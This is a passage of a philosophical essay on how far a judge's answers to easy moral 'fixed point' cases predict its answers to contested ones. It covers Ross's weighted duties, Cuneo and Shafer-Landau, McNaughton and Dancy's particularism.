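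It stops when she reaches the cases that people dispute. McNaughton explains why a follower of Ross would think it wrong to kill one person to save one other. The life saved balances the life lost, and the separate duty not to harm people then decides the matter. Let *h* be the extra weight of that duty, measured in lives. Killing one person to save *n* others is justified only if

*n* − 1 − *h* > 0.

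A judge for whom *h* = 3 and a judge for whom *h* = 10 will agree that it is wrong to kill one person to save one. If killing one would save five, the first judge will approve, because 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, and the second will not. A third judge, who thinks that no number of lives could justify killing an innocent person, will agree with the second judge about saving five but disagree with both about saving a thousand.

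Comparisons between promises and needs have the same problem. Suppose that helping a stranger look for his glasses has a weight of 0.5 and saving a drowning child has a weight of 500. Nearly everyone would agree that the woman should abandon her friend to save the child but not to look for the glasses. A judge who gave her promise a weight of 0.1 or 1,000 would get one of these cases wrong, while Clara and Martin would get both right. The two cases restrict the promise's weight only to between 0.5 and 500, a thousandfold range.

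More comparisons would narrow the range, but the tester could not use them to choose between Clara and Martin if both are careful judges. Suppose careful people give the promise weights between 1 and 6. They will all agree about needs that weigh less than 1 or more than 6, and will disagree about some of those in between. If the tester uses only comparisons on which careful people agree, they will all pass. To tell them apart, she would have to ask about a contested case, such as a need with a weight of 3.

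One exception is that people sometimes disagree because they have not noticed what follows from comparisons they already accept. If everyone agrees that a life outweighs a promise and that the promise outweighs a day's wages, they should also agree that the life outweighs the wages. A tester could use agreed comparisons to settle such a dispute, but the chain would have to be short, because a long series of plausible comparisons can lead to the implausible conclusion that a long enough itch is worse than a day of torture.

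### Can a deeper principle connect the list?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau consider the objection that the fixed points are an "unconnected heap of duties", a complaint often made about Ross. According to this objection, a moral theory needs a unifying structure to explain why the claims on the list are true and to work out what to do in cases the list doesn't cover. Desaulniers, in *Rossian Moral Pluralism*, discusses two related objections from Brad Hooker: that Ross's duties lack justification because no founding principle supports them, and that his theory often fails to give a definite answer.

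Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that the fixed points need not be basic and may follow from Ross's duties or from one supreme principle. They add that the fixed points could still be conceptual truths, because a claim can owe its truth to the nature of its concepts and also follow from something more basic. They think nobody yet knows how systematic morality is.

The case for testing judges on easy questions would be strongest if a single principle lay behind all of morality. Someone who can work out where a dropped stone will land because she understands gravity can also work out the path of a comet. Similarly, a judge that condemned killing for fun by applying that one principle would also have the right principle to apply to assisted suicide.

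Although there is such a principle, a judge who passes has not necessarily found it. Many principles can fit the same easy cases, just as many curves can pass through the same two points on a graph. Kantians and rule utilitarians each believe they have found the principle behind the easy cases, and at most one of them is right. The Principle of Befittingness that Bengson and colleagues propose has a similar limitation. Both sides in the dispute over assisted suicide could say that their answer befits the patient, so knowing that a judge accepts the principle would not tell us which answer the judge would give.

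McNaughton defends Ross by showing how Ross reduces many ordinary duties to a few basic ones, without looking for a single principle behind them. Paying a debt is one way of keeping a promise, so it always has something in its favour. The duty to obey the law combines gratitude for what the state has provided, an implicit promise that people make by continuing to live in the country, and the good that laws do. A few basic duties can therefore bear on many subjects, including some that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list leaves out, such as taxes and civil disobedience. McNaughton compares the basic duties to Euclid's five axioms, which nobody dismisses as a disconnected list even though none of them follows from the others.

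The comparison with geometry helps up to a point, and Ross explains where it fails. If two sides of a triangle are equal, two of its angles are equal, whatever else is true of the triangle. But an act that keeps a promise can also injure someone, which counts against it. Premises about what counts for and against an act let us derive more premises of the same kind, but we can't derive a verdict without also assigning weights to those considerations.

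The weights may themselves be unnoticed conceptual truths, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do not offer a proof of this for any disputed question, and nothing they say about the concept of wrongness suggests how one would begin. They insist that conceptual truths need not be obvious, and obvious premises can have surprising consequences. Most people who can count could not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but they can follow Euclid's proof in a few minutes. A similar proof that a wish to die outweighs a family's grief would make the fixed points much more useful. Even then, it would be better to show the judge the proof than to infer from the easy cases that the judge already knows it.

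### Reasons that change sides

So far we have assumed that a consideration counts the same way wherever it appears. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. He is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles.

Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of an argument that people who admire conventional marriage because it reflects a long-term commitment ought to admire the same commitment in gay relationships. The argument takes a feature that people value in a familiar case and applies it to a disputed one, which is what a tester would like a judge to do. But it assumes that the feature has the same value in both cases, and Levine points out that the value of some features changes from case to case. Pleasure is often good, but a guard's pleasure in a prisoner's humiliation makes the situation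 worse.

Dancy gives more examples in *Moral Particularism*, his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against an intrusive law. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, but if he is sweating because he is torturing someone, Dancy sees nothing good in it.

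In the model, this means the signs can change as well as the weights. A judge who has learned from easy cases that a consideration counts in favour of an act may count it in favour where it should count against. Dancy thinks experience of other cases is still useful, because people learn from it what to look out for. They may conclude that a feature which mattered before might matter again, but not that it must.

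Some philosophers try to measure a moral consideration by asking what would follow if it were the only relevant one. Dancy compares this to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with no other players on the field. His criticism applies closely to the fixed points when words such as "merely" remove the competing considerations. Dancy also compares moral competence with knowing how to use the word "and". Someone who knew only that it joins two statements would be puzzled by "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". On this view, a fixed point tests one standard use of a moral idea, and a competent judge has to know many such uses.

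Particularists don't have to reject the fixed points. Dancy allows that some reasons may count the same way in every case, and only denies that morality depends on them. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weaker particularism on which only some considerations count differently from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Ravi Thakral's view that most moral principles resemble "tigers have stripes", which is true even though some tigers have none. The principle against torturing babies just for fun may be more like the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess, which has no exceptions. If Thakral is right, the fixed points are unusual among moral principles, and a tester can't assume that the rest also hold without exception.

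Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reject particularism. Other critics argue that Dancy's examples prove less than he thinks, because the changes they describe may follow rules. Kant, on one reading, thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Whether happiness counts then changes from case to case, as in Dancy's examples, but a principle governs the change.

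McNaughton's account of Ross explains other changes by distinguishing derived duties from basic ones. Lying is normally wrong because it harms people and breaks an implicit promise to be truthful. In the card game Cheat, everyone has agreed to lie and nobody is harmed, so lying is not wrong there. The basic duties have not changed, and a judge who understands them can work out why the lie is harmless.

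Selim Berker raises a different objection to particularism in *Particular Reasons*. Particularists, Berker notes, think it futile to look even for a long list of basic principles. They also deny that any formula of manageable length, such as adding up weights, leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. According to the encyclopedia's account, Berker thinks this leaves them unable to explain what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. This is a serious problem for Dancy's version, but it offers a tester little reassurance, because there could be a formula that neither she nor the judge knows.

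She can learn from the dispute without settling it. Even Dancy's critics accept that familiar considerations such as lying can lose their force, so she can test whether a judge's answers change when this happens. She could ask whether it is wrong to lie to a customer about a car's brakes, and then whether it is wrong to bluff at cards. She could also ask whether a man should keep a promise to repay a loan, and then a promise to help with a burglary. The answers are nearly as certain as the fixed points, and a judge that applies only memorised rules against lying and breaking promises will get the second question in each pair wrong.

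The woman with the ailing father faces a question of this kind too. Suppose he no longer remembers her promise never to move him into a home. Some careful people will say the promise binds her as much as ever, and others that it binds her less or not at all. She can ask an adviser which view is right, but she can't use the answer as an anchor.
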